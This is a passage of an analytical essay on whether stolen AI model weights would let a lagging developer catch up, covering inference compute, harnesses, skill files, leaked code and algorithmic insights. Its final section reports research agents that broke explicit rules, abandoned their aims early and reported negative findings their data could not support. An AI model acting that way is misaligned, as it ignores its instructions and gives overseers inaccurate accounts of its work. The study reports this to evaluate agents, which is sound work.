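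On 5 May, about nine weeks later, the SGLang team reported reading 52,300 tokens and writing 22,300 a second per server, on twelve servers with H100 chips. The team said it had nearly matched DeepSeek, but the two sets of figures are hard to compare. H100s have faster connections than H800s, and the team used inputs of 2,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek's conversations were longer on average. For more than half of its input, DeepSeek also reused stored results from earlier requests, which takes little computation.

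The SGLang team also found that its servers generated up to five times as many output tokens with this technique as when they split the model in the ordinary way. A follower without this know-how would have needed up to five times as many chips to generate the same output. The advantage lasted only about two months after DeepSeek explained its method, but the leading American developers do not usually explain theirs.

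By the end of 2025, other companies could serve DeepSeek's models at higher speeds than DeepSeek did. Li and colleagues calculated that customers who chose among the companies selling DeepSeek-V3.2 would get about 90% more speed than they would from DeepSeek itself. But a company can raise the speed each customer sees by putting fewer users on each server, so this does not show that anyone was getting more work out of each chip.

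### A fleet for 30,000 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 30,000 AI agents had been doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time during August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An agent here is a copy of a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools. A follower who stole the model and wanted a workforce of the same size could estimate the hardware from the formula

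simultaneous agents = servers × tokens per second per server ÷ tokens per second per agent

Anthropic does not publish the speed of its servers, so this estimate uses DeepSeek's figures. A server that generates 14,800 tokens a second can produce output for about 700 agents at 21 tokens a second each, so 30,000 agents would need 43 servers.

Agents read far more than they write, because they go through files, search results and the record of what they have already done. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, put the ratio at between 5 and 15 tokens read for each one written. Their preprint contradicts itself on some accuracy figures, but the ratio is a plausible starting point. Counting both kinds of work, the number of servers is

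*N* × *s* × (1/*W* + *r*/*R*)

where *N* is the number of agents, *s* is the tokens each agent writes per second, *r* is the number of tokens read for each one written, and *W* and *R* are a server's writing and reading speeds. With *r* at 10, the reading takes 85 servers and the total comes to 128, or about 1,000 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, they would cost about $49,000 a day.

| What changes | Servers | Chips |
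|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 128 | 1,000 |
| Agents read 5 tokens for each one they write | 85 | 700 |
| Agents read 15 tokens for each one they write | 171 | 1,400 |
| The follower has H20s, which take seven times as long to read | 641 | 5,100 |
| The model takes ten times as much work per token | 1,280 | 10,200 |
| H20s, and ten times as much work per token | 6,410 | 51,000 |

The factor of seven is roughly the ratio of an H800's arithmetic speed to an H20's. The factor of ten is a guess that allows for a newer and larger model, or for a follower who runs it inefficiently.

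Anthropic's other figures allow a rough check. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. If these were the same 30,000 agents, each made one about every 80 seconds. In that time, each agent in the calculation would write about 1,700 tokens and read 17,000. The writing figure seems high, but the reading figure may be too low, since an agent in the middle of a long task may reread 100,000 tokens at every step. That would raise the total to about 550 servers, or 4,400 chips. The true total would probably be lower, because most of the text would be unchanged from the previous step and the server could reuse its stored results.

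At this scale, the figures are evidence against the compute reply. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, twice as many chips as in the basic estimate. Analysts expected Nvidia to sell more than a million H20s in China in 2024 alone, and 51,000 chips is about 5% of that. A small company could not get that many, but one of China's largest technology companies probably could, and the Chinese government certainly could.

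The estimate covers only the compute needed to run the agents. Agents doing AI research also need chips for experiments, which could use much more compute than the agents themselves.

### When good answers need a lot of compute

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) suggests that the number of chips needed to run a model could rise sharply. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model did better on hard mathematics problems when it spent more compute on each one. Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much compute to run a model can improve results as much as using three to ten times as much to train it, although the gains often level off after a few further tenfold increases.

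He asks what would happen if training stopped producing much better models and developers got their gains by using 100 times as much inference on each task. The same chips could then run only a hundredth as many copies. A thief would still avoid the cost of training but would have to pay for inference, which would be most of the total cost. The hundredfold increase would raise the basic estimate above from 1,000 chips to about 100,000.

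Some products already work this way on a smaller scale. According to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*, Kimi K2 Thinking has a "heavy" mode that follows eight lines of reasoning at once and combines the results, using eight times the usual compute. Anyone can download the model, but using this mode all day requires enough chips to run it.

Much depends on whether developers spend the extra inference on answering customers or on training. For training, they can have a model work for a long time on many problems and then train the next model on the best answers. This puts the ability into the weights, where a thief can get it. DeepSeek's smaller models learned much of their mathematics this way, from R1's worked answers. Ord considers the effects of using inference for training more ambiguous, and he does not claim to know which use developers will mostly choose. He also became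 a little more cautious during 2025. In the February abstract of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, he wrote that heavy inference for customers would "lower the importance" of securing weights, but by October he had changed this to "somewhat lower".

Ord makes an exception for thieves who want only a few very good answers, for example about chemical or biological weapons. They could put all their compute into those questions, and heavier inference would make more models good enough. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post, adds that models which rely on inference may need fewer weights to reach the same ability, and would then be easier to smuggle out. But according to the post, the country with more chips and electricity might still win after a theft by a state.

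Ord's argument is mainly about money, and it is strongest for a model that the thief could otherwise have rented. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, agrees that a thief short of chips would not profit from selling access, because the original developer could undercut him. But nobody can rent an unreleased model. Banerjee gives the hypothetical example of one that makes research five times as fast, and argues that a lagging country could use it internally to catch up much more easily.

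### A few copies or a workforce

The reply that a thief would need a lot of compute hardly applies to some of the most worrying uses of a stolen model, such as planning a cyberattack or answering questions about a weapon, because a few copies would be enough. The same is true of distillation, since a few copies could generate a lot of training data. If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic complained about came to 16 billion tokens, a DeepSeek server could write that much in about twelve and a half days. Even if the stolen model took ten times as much work per token, ten servers could do it in the same time.

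Computing power does limit a workforce of copied models that has to compete with the leader's. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their list of large AI machines, and China about 15%. The list ran only to March 2025 and covered perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese operators may disclose less. American companies have since spent heavily on data centres, while export rules have limited what China can buy, so the gap has probably grown. Nobody has published a reliable count for late 2026.

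National totals also overstate how many chips one follower could use, because those chips belong to many companies that need them to train models and serve customers. According to *Our latest work*, a list of research by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI, demand for tokens in May 2026 seemed to be growing much faster than supply. A follower that wanted thousands of chips to run stolen agents might have to take them from paying customers or from training its own next model.

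Stealing the weights would not change how many chips either side has. If both sides ran the model equally efficiently on the same share of their chips, a leader with five times as many chips could run five times as many agents, however much inference each agent needed. The follower would have had fewer agents before the theft too, and they would have been worse.

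## The tools, records and people around a model

A follower with enough chips and a correctly running copy of the model still lacks the leader's harness, records and instructions, and the staff who choose what the model should work on and judge the results.

The tools, records and people around a model protect a lead only if they make a large difference and the follower can't steal or replace them. The harness sometimes makes an enormous difference.

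### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them, and the score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports results from 3 September 2026 in which the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

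A model keeps nothing from one request to the next unless the software sends it again, and the two harnesses differ in what they carry forward. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every developer's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record of a game when it grows too long, which OpenAI calls compaction.

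The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, so comparing scores from the same setting is fairer.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the maximum setting, the second harness added about 36 points and cut the cost of the test from $26,098 to $17,332. With that harness, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score.

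OpenAI had explained why five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that turning on the same two features raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the test's public games. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The model could look up its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept, so they had learned to rely on reasoning that the harness removed.

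ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation, though OpenAI has an obvious reason to blame the test for a low score. Any paying customer can use both features, which OpenAI recommended in a public post. A thief would have an easier time than a customer, because his own computers would generate the reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers. The harness made a large difference here, but it would have done little to protect OpenAI from someone who had the weights.

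### What the harness adds to other work

Games that punish forgetting are an extreme case. For a wider view, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 6,627 tasks drawn from 54 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Each model did every task three times in its developer's own harness and three times in Terminus-2, a harness that all eight shared. The computing cost more than $300,000. The researchers then fitted a statistical model of roughly this form:

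score = benchmark + model + harness + chance

The benchmark term accounts for some tests being harder than others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst model was 0.451, and the gap between the best and worst harness was 0.087. By this measure, the model mattered about five times as much as the harness.

That ratio depends on what the researchers chose to compare. Their models ranged from very cheap to very strong, while all the harnesses were competent, so the model was bound to look important. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) instead compares three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, each tested in three harness configurations on 100 programming tasks. In six of nine comparisons, changing the harness reversed which of two models did better. The harness can therefore determine which of two similar models performs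 better, but it can't make a weak model strong. *MedicalHarness* (2026) reports an intermediate result for medical tasks, where the model accounted for 58% of the variation in results, the harness for 12%, particular combinations of the two for 12%, and chance for the rest.

A thief mainly needs to know how well a leader's model works in somebody else's harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) comes closest to answering this. It tested seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, which is Anthropic's coding product, and two free ones, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small program that gives the model only a command line. Unlike most researchers, Liu and Han also repeated runs with nothing changed, to measure how much the results vary by chance. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks (the median across comparisons),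 the same share as running the same harness again. Switching models changed 26%.

One of the seven was Claude Opus 5.5, a leading Anthropic model whose weights are secret. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, it solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs. It solved 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode, which are both free. On 391 mostly easier tasks, Claude Code was about two points ahead of each free harness, a gap that could be chance. Someone who stole the weights but not Claude Code would apparently lose very little on this kind of work.

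Some models work badly with some harnesses. With one Alibaba model, OpenCode fell eight to nine points behind the other two harnesses, probably because it did not prompt the model to continue when an answer hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Cost varied more than success, and with one model the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, which would matter to a thief short of chips. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) reports a larger gap for a leading model. On long tasks involving several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 92.3% of the time in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. But a thief can try several harnesses and keep the best one.

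Leading developers also adapt the harness and the model to each other, so a thief who takes only one loses some of the benefit. *MoHA* (2026) describes software that analyses long videos. A harness tuned for GPT-5.5 raised that model's score from 66.2 to 77.3 but lowered an Alibaba model's score from 53.9 to 50.4. The Alibaba model reached 65.2 with a harness tuned for it. Tuning does sometimes carry over to other models. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness tuned with one OpenAI model improved all six other models tested, by 4 to 23 points.

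A model trained inside one harness can also come to depend on it. In *CoTrace* (2026), two versions of a model solved 10 and 12 more tasks on the test used during development, but almost no more on another set of tasks in a different harness. The change of tasks explains some of that loss, but the researchers also found that changing only the harness materially affected what the same weights could do. A stolen model might therefore perform worse without its developer's harness. Liu and Han's results for Opus 5.5 suggest that the loss is small in ordinary programming.

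The software around a model, called its harness, may make little difference in the work that matters most to a technological lead. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports tests of three models in three harness settings on long AI research and development tasks. The models' best scores out of three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between settings, and the models ranked in the same order each time. Average scores varied more, mainly because some harnesses produced more bad attempts. A thief with enough chips can get around that by trying again.

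### Writing the company down for its agents

A general model's training covers the public conventions of programming but not how one company does things. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes the usual result. An AI agent guesses at the company's rules and breaks one, an engineer corrects it, and it breaks the next. The failed attempts fill up the limited text the model can take in at once, which makes its later work worse. Senior engineers also spend their time on corrections.

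Bakal, who works at Yahoo, recommends skill files, each a short package of instructions for one kind of task. A skill file states the task's purpose, the steps, the tools to use, the rules that apply and what to do next, and it can include a small program that checks the result. The harness gives the model the file when the task comes up. Suppose a bank never changes its payment system on the last day of the month, because a change that day once delayed everybody's wages. A new engineer would learn this from a colleague. A skill file can give an agent the rule and the reason, along with a program that blocks the change on that day.

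According to Bakal, Yahoo had 87 of these files in use, and 67 engineers who answered an anonymous survey estimated that they saved an average of 2.6 hours a week. Bakal, who designed the system, collected these estimates himself. He also cites two studies of simpler instruction files. In one, the files cut the agents' running time by 28%. In the other, they lowered the share of tasks completed and raised costs by more than 20%. He thinks the results differ because of how well the files were written, which is plausible, but his survey cannot settle it.

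Much of what skill files contain is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, which companies used to pass on in conversation. Companies now have a reason to write it all down in a standard form. A thief could smuggle out the resulting small set of text files far more easily than a terabyte of weights, and a rival's agents could follow the instructions at once.

Most of those instructions would be useless to the rival, though. Yahoo's procedure for changing its systems helps only people who work on those systems. A follower with a stolen model needs skill files about its own business, which its staff have to write. That work takes time but requires no invention, and a follower that already uses open-weight models will have done some of it before the theft.

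### How written practice goes stale

Stolen procedures would lose value as the work changes, even for a rival in the same line of work. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) builds an economic model of this, dividing a firm's work into tasks that AI can already do from written knowledge and tasks that still need an experienced person's judgement. In the model, companies that sell AI become able to do most of the judgement tasks over time by learning from all their customers. The rest depend on knowledge specific to the firm, such as its clients, its old computer systems, its regulator's habits and the reasons for a decision in 2019. Only the firm's senior staff can put this knowledge into a usable form, and it keeps becoming obsolete as the work changes.

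A little arithmetic shows what that does to a stolen copy. Let *F* be the share of a firm's special tasks that its records cover correctly. Each year the staff write up a fraction *c* of what the records miss, and changes in the work spoil a fraction *r* of what they cover. The change in a year is

*c*(1 − *F*) − *rF*

and *F* settles where the two parts balance, at *c*/(*c* + *r*). If *c* is 40% and *r* is 20%, the firm's records cover two-thirds of its special tasks for as long as the staff keep writing. A thief's copy has the loss without the additions. It covers 53% after one year, 43% after two and 34% after three.

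Those rates are invented, and real ones surely vary between trades. Catrinescu has no measurement of how fast experts' judgement passes into AI systems either, and calls that rate the least certain number in the model. A thief with skilled staff in the same business could update the stolen records as they aged. Like stolen manuals, the records go out of date fastest for someone who doesn't understand them.

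Public written knowledge can also stop growing. Catrinescu points to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answered each other's questions and where AI developers found much of the coding knowledge for their early models. The site received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models existed, but it sped up once programmers could ask a model instead. Fewer people will now discuss the faults of new programming tools in public, and more of the answers will sit in the private logs of AI companies and their customers, which makes those logs more useful to a thief.

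### People who choose the work and check it

Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in a study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Besides writing code, people have to decide what to build, test it, agree that it is ready, and fit it in with everything else.

The two figures give a rough idea of how much work remains for people. If coding takes up a share *s* of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part *k* times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

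1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times as fast. An increase of 180% makes *k* equal to 2.8. For releases to rise by 30%, *s* has to be about 36%, so coding would be little more than a third of the job. With that share, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. This treats all the extra activity as useful code, and some of it was probably code that nobody needed. In that case the gap is partly a matter of poor results, and people are still the ones who have to sort the good code from the bad.

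Checking is hard, even for test problems that experts wrote with care, and AI can do some of it, but not as well as people. Shi and colleagues found that about a third of the candidates for the hardest tasks in their collection were broken. One test rejected correct programs because it required an exact wording for messages that the instructions never specified. After filtering the tasks with an AI model, the researchers still needed 14 experienced people to review the rest. They also had a model sort failed attempts into types. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two people doing this agreed with each other at 0.66, and the model agreed with the human verdicts at 0.51.

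A follower that copies a model doesn't get the leader's staff. This protects the lead only where the leader's people have judgement that the follower's lack, as the weapons designers did. The most important example is the researchers who know how to train the next model. For ordinary software, the follower's staff need not be any worse, since a large Chinese technology company has thousands of engineers who can specify a feature and test it. The need for people then slows the leader and the follower about equally.

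The leader's own staff may also lose their judgement. Catrinescu cites a study of four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. Comparing two periods cannot rule out every other cause, but the drop is large. In Catrinescu's simulation, a firm that gives its juniors' work to AI stops producing seniors. Its ability to do what AI can't falls by 41% by 2035 and by 79% by 2050, though its output barely suffers at first. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions. If they are roughly right, a leader can lose the tacit knowledge that thieves cannot copy, even if nothing is stolen.

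### What leaked and what an engineer took

The harness and the written records are files, and people have already lost or taken both. Claude Code normally reaches customers in scrambled form, but on 30 March 2026 Anthropic published a new version with a file that let anyone unscramble it. Nolan (2026) reports that this exposed around 500,000 lines of code, days after Anthropic accidentally made close to 3,000 other files public. According to *Inside Claude Code*, users made more than 40,000 copies before Anthropic removed the code. Anthropic told reporters it was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" (The Hacker News, 2026).

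The leak exposed unreleased Anthropic features, but Liu and Han's results suggest that it gave away little ability, because the free harnesses did about as well with Anthropic's own model. The code did not age badly either. With a release of Claude Code from a year earlier, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, came within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard problems. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 successive versions of one harness, which found no significant improvement in scores while token use nearly doubled. A harness goes out of date mainly when a new model relies on something that the old software leaves out, as ARC-AGI-3 showed with retained reasoning.

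The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom American prosecutors charged in 2024, involved more valuable documents. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a press release of January 2026, describes the trial evidence. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal account on Google's cloud service. The pages covered the design of Google's AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, he founded a company in China and told investors he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's.

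The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended at the time that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison, NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. Ding's lawyers said in a motion that the jury had found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets unproven, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026). He is appealing.

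The case shows that one employee could copy this sort of material for most of a year. It does not show how useful the documents would have been, because prosecutors had to prove that Ding took secrets, not that anyone could build from them. Ding told investors that "we have experience" with Google's system and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it". He was offering them someone who had worked on the system as well as the documents about it, a combination that the British bomb programme also relied on. The documents describe equipment from 2023 or earlier, and a designer starting now would want the newer generation.

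### Sorting the layers

| Layer | Can a thief keep it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Copyable | It is code, and free versions often do as well |
| Logs of experts at work | Copyable | A rival can train on them, and general skill lasts |
| Skill files and procedures | Copyable but quick to go stale | They describe one firm at one time |
| Designs for chips and data centres | Copyable but quick to go stale | Each generation of equipment replaces the last |
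| Staff who set tasks and check results | Not copyable | Their judgement is not in any file |

The logs include drafts that experts corrected, answers they rejected, and conversations in which they steered an agent back on course. Parts of them concern the firm's own affairs and go out of date, as a skill file does. But a model can learn from them how a good engineer or lawyer thinks, and GPT-4o extracted a usable guide to tutoring from a few hundred such records. A leader's logs could be more useful to a follower that can train models than the leader's procedures and harness combined. Logs are also harder to secure than weights, because they accumulate wherever people work.

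Staff judgement is the only layer in the table that a thief can't copy, but a follower can hire the people who have it. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace the movement of AI workers between more than 16,000 American companies. Companies became more productive when they hired from firms that had invested in AI, and the effect was two to three times as large as for other information technology. The gains came mostly from workers whose previous firms had few levels of management and experimented rapidly. Wang and colleagues think these workers had seen a wider range of the work.

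Their data mostly predate the current models and cover all kinds of companies, so leading AI developers may differ. The researchers mention that Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages of $200 million to $500 million in 2025, then laid off more than 600 people from its AI division that October, which suggests that buying talent doesn't guarantee using it well. Losing a person to a rival is in one way worse for the leader than having a file stolen, because the leader keeps its own copy of the file but no longer has the person. But it finds out immediately when someone leaves, and can offer the next person more money to stay.

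## Copying the skill of AI research

A model that drafts good contracts has a lawyer's skill in its weights, but that doesn't make it good at training a better model. The developer's researchers have that skill. They know which data to use, which design changes are worth testing, and when to give up on a training run. To build a successor, a follower that steals the model needs either the researchers' know-how or a model good enough at research to do their job.

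### What RAND means by an algorithmic insight

RAND followed its study of how to secure weights with one about know-how. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, define an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance by making it more capable or cheaper to run. The definition covers both the idea and the practical work of making it function. It takes in the whole life of a model:

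- designs, training methods and ways of cleaning data, which matter before and during the main training run;
- techniques that improve a model afterwards, such as training on people's ratings;
- techniques for running the finished model, including compression and harnesses.

Weights, raw data and chips don't count, and neither does anything already public.

Insights matter because they can substitute for chips. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a follower using year-old techniques needs nearly three times (2^(12/8)) as much compute as the leader to get the same result.

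A small follower would gain much less than that from the leader's techniques. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports an experiment in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the size of leading models. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as training runs get bigger, and only the remaining factor of about 2.6 came from changes that help at any size. Most of the value of these insights therefore goes to developers who already have a lot of chips.

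### Secrets short enough to say aloud

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect.

| Property | Theft is easier when |
|---|---|
| Complexity and size | The idea is short enough for one person to memorise |
| Access | Many employees need it to do their jobs |
| Medium and location | It sits in many places, such as code, slides, chat messages and people's heads |
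| Observability | Outsiders can work it out from how the product behaves |

Transferability and shelf life also affect how much a thief would want an insight. Transferability is how well the insight works with other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays useful before something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it, which can be weeks or years.

They see no strong connection between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the transformer, the design behind almost all language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. For each fragment of text, a transformer calculates how relevant the other fragments are and mixes in information from them in proportion. An engineer who already understood language models could learn a lot from that sentence. Security and AI experts at RAND's workshop said such an idea could leak through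 an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Another example is the balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on, which Tadepalli counts among the field's easier gains. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that developers had been building models too large for their training data. Their rule of thumb was about 20 tokens for each weight. They needed hundreds of training runs to find this rule, which can be passed on in a few seconds.

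Know-how like this is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, so a lead that rests on it was never very safe, even without AI. Other know-how is much harder to take, such as a training system that runs to tens of thousands of lines of code. Some exists only as a researcher's sense of what tends to work.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation as the main protection, dividing the work so that few people know a whole secret. They set out five levels of security for insights, parallel to RAND's levels for weights. The higher levels call for isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and conversations. At the workshop in May 2025, participants rated human spying as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. These ratings are the opinions of 20 experts, half of whom took part remotely.

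Compartments also make tacit knowledge harder to pass on. A junior researcher learns judgement by watching senior colleagues choose between experiments, and strict compartments would keep the junior from seeing those choices. A leader that protects its short secrets this way may slow its own researchers in learning a skill that a rival could not have stolen anyway.

### A working model or a recipe

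Stolen weights give a thief a model they can use without doing any research. A thief who steals an insight still has to train a model, but the insight can improve every model they train from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training on people's ratings. Somebody who had stolen that method before its inventors published it could have made every language model they trained much easier to use.

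For this reason they consider some insights more valuable than any single model. They argue this without measuring it, and deliberately don't estimate what a particular theft would be worth. They add that a recipe is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. A criminal gang could use a stolen model but could do very little with a stolen training method except sell it, while one of the large Chinese developers could use both.

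Banerjee thinks stolen weights reveal little about how the developer did its research, apart from the architecture, but he expects the thief would probably have taken many of the developer's secrets too.

### What Microsoft couldn't find out about o1

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is the closest thing to a test of what a company learns from having another company's model. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI, ran OpenAI's models in its own data centres and sold access to them. According to Wenxuecity (2025), a Chinese-language website, the deal gave Microsoft priority use of OpenAI's technology and a share in its core algorithms. Semafor reported in 2024 that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's in-house AI unit, was auditing OpenAI's code.

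In the autumn of that year, Suleyman asked OpenAI's staff on a video call how they had got their o1 model to reason at length before answering. Holmes of The Information got the story from someone on the call and two Microsoft employees who heard about it afterwards. Suleyman was annoyed that OpenAI had not supplied documentation. Wenxuecity adds that the meeting ended early because OpenAI had not kept to the terms on sharing technology. Microsoft had the right to use OpenAI's models and, by these accounts, a right to the algorithms, but it still didn't know how to make a model like o1.

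The sources for all this seem to be on Microsoft's side, and the later accounts probably repeat Holmes's reporting. A summary on Investing.com, *Microsoft’s AI unit aims for self-sufficiency, develops new models* (2025), credits that reporting.

The case is good evidence that using a model doesn't teach anyone how to build it. It is weaker evidence that the missing know-how was tacit, because Suleyman was asking for documents, which OpenAI could presumably have written. DeepSeek's later work also suggests that the method could be put into words. In January 2025, a few months after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek described how it had trained R1 to reason. It had no partnership with OpenAI, and the answers it allegedly collected from OpenAI's models would not have revealed how OpenAI trained o1. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders notice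 easily and can reverse-engineer. Knowing that the approach worked was a large part of the secret, as it had been for the Soviet bomb designers.

Microsoft took longer to get there. By March 2025, according to Wenxuecity, Suleyman's team had trained models that nearly matched those of OpenAI and Anthropic on general tests, and was working on reasoning models. Its first reasoning model built from scratch, MAI-Thinking-1, came out in 2026, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Microsoft chose this slower route over distilling someone else's model. Suleyman told Semafor that distillation is a shortcut that often leads to a dead end: "You’ve basically stuffed your model full of somebody else’s knowledge". He was promoting his own company's models, but he has a point about know-how. A team that distils sees the other model's answers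 but not why its developers chose their data, and it gets no practice in making those choices.

### What developers pay for researchers

The amount developers pay researchers is another sign that written insights are not enough. The smallest of Meta's reported offers to researchers in 2025 was $200 million, which would have covered the estimated cost of running 30,000 agents for 11 years.

These offers don't show how much of the researchers' value came from tacit knowledge. An employer that hires someone from a rival also gets the secrets that person remembers. If those secrets were short, Meta may have been paying partly for information that the researchers could pass on in a few conversations. The offers also date from before agents could do much research, so they are a poor guide to how employers now compare researchers with agents.

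Staff growth at AI companies suggests that many people can learn the work fairly quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that headcount at Anthropic and OpenAI grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. At that rate, at least half of the staff have been there for less than a year, and at least two-thirds if headcount triples. American weapons designers took five years to become useful. Either AI developers' know-how is much easier to pick up, or it is concentrated in a few people while the newcomers do work that depends on it less. The enormous pay packages fit the second explanation. The headcounts include sales and office staff, who would account for some of the growth.

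### How much AI research the models already do

A follower may not need the leader's researchers if it can steal a model that does their work. Two leading developers have published claims about how close their models are to doing this work.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint. The figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, the model does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

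Anthropic rated itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and judged how far Claude had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check whether Claude leads the difficult categories or just the routine ones. The rise from under 1% is too large to be only noise, but a small change in how the raters distinguished AL3 from AL4 could have contributed to it.

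OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This claim also rested on the company's own measurement. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took an agent four to eight hours.

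Other evidence of the speed-up is just as hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues list a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic document that estimated a roughly fourfold gain. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people then struggled to review all that code, and review became the bottleneck.

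### When the original authors marked the agents' papers

Most independent tests of AI research give the agent a number to improve, such as the time a small model takes to train. Agents now do better than human experts on several of these tests. According to Cunningham and colleagues, leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, though they often fail at difficult debugging.

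Real research often has no such number. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research by giving them the questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then marked the agents' results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

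Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, extra money for chips, its own computer and full internet access. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started well, with ideas close to those the human researchers had pursued. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and reported negative findings that such data could not support. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They stopped with hours and more than half of the $3,000 left, although their papers did not meet the standard they had set for themselves. They also broke explicit rules, including the length limit.

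Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems. Over dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended accepting either paper, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text, when they should have started again with better data.

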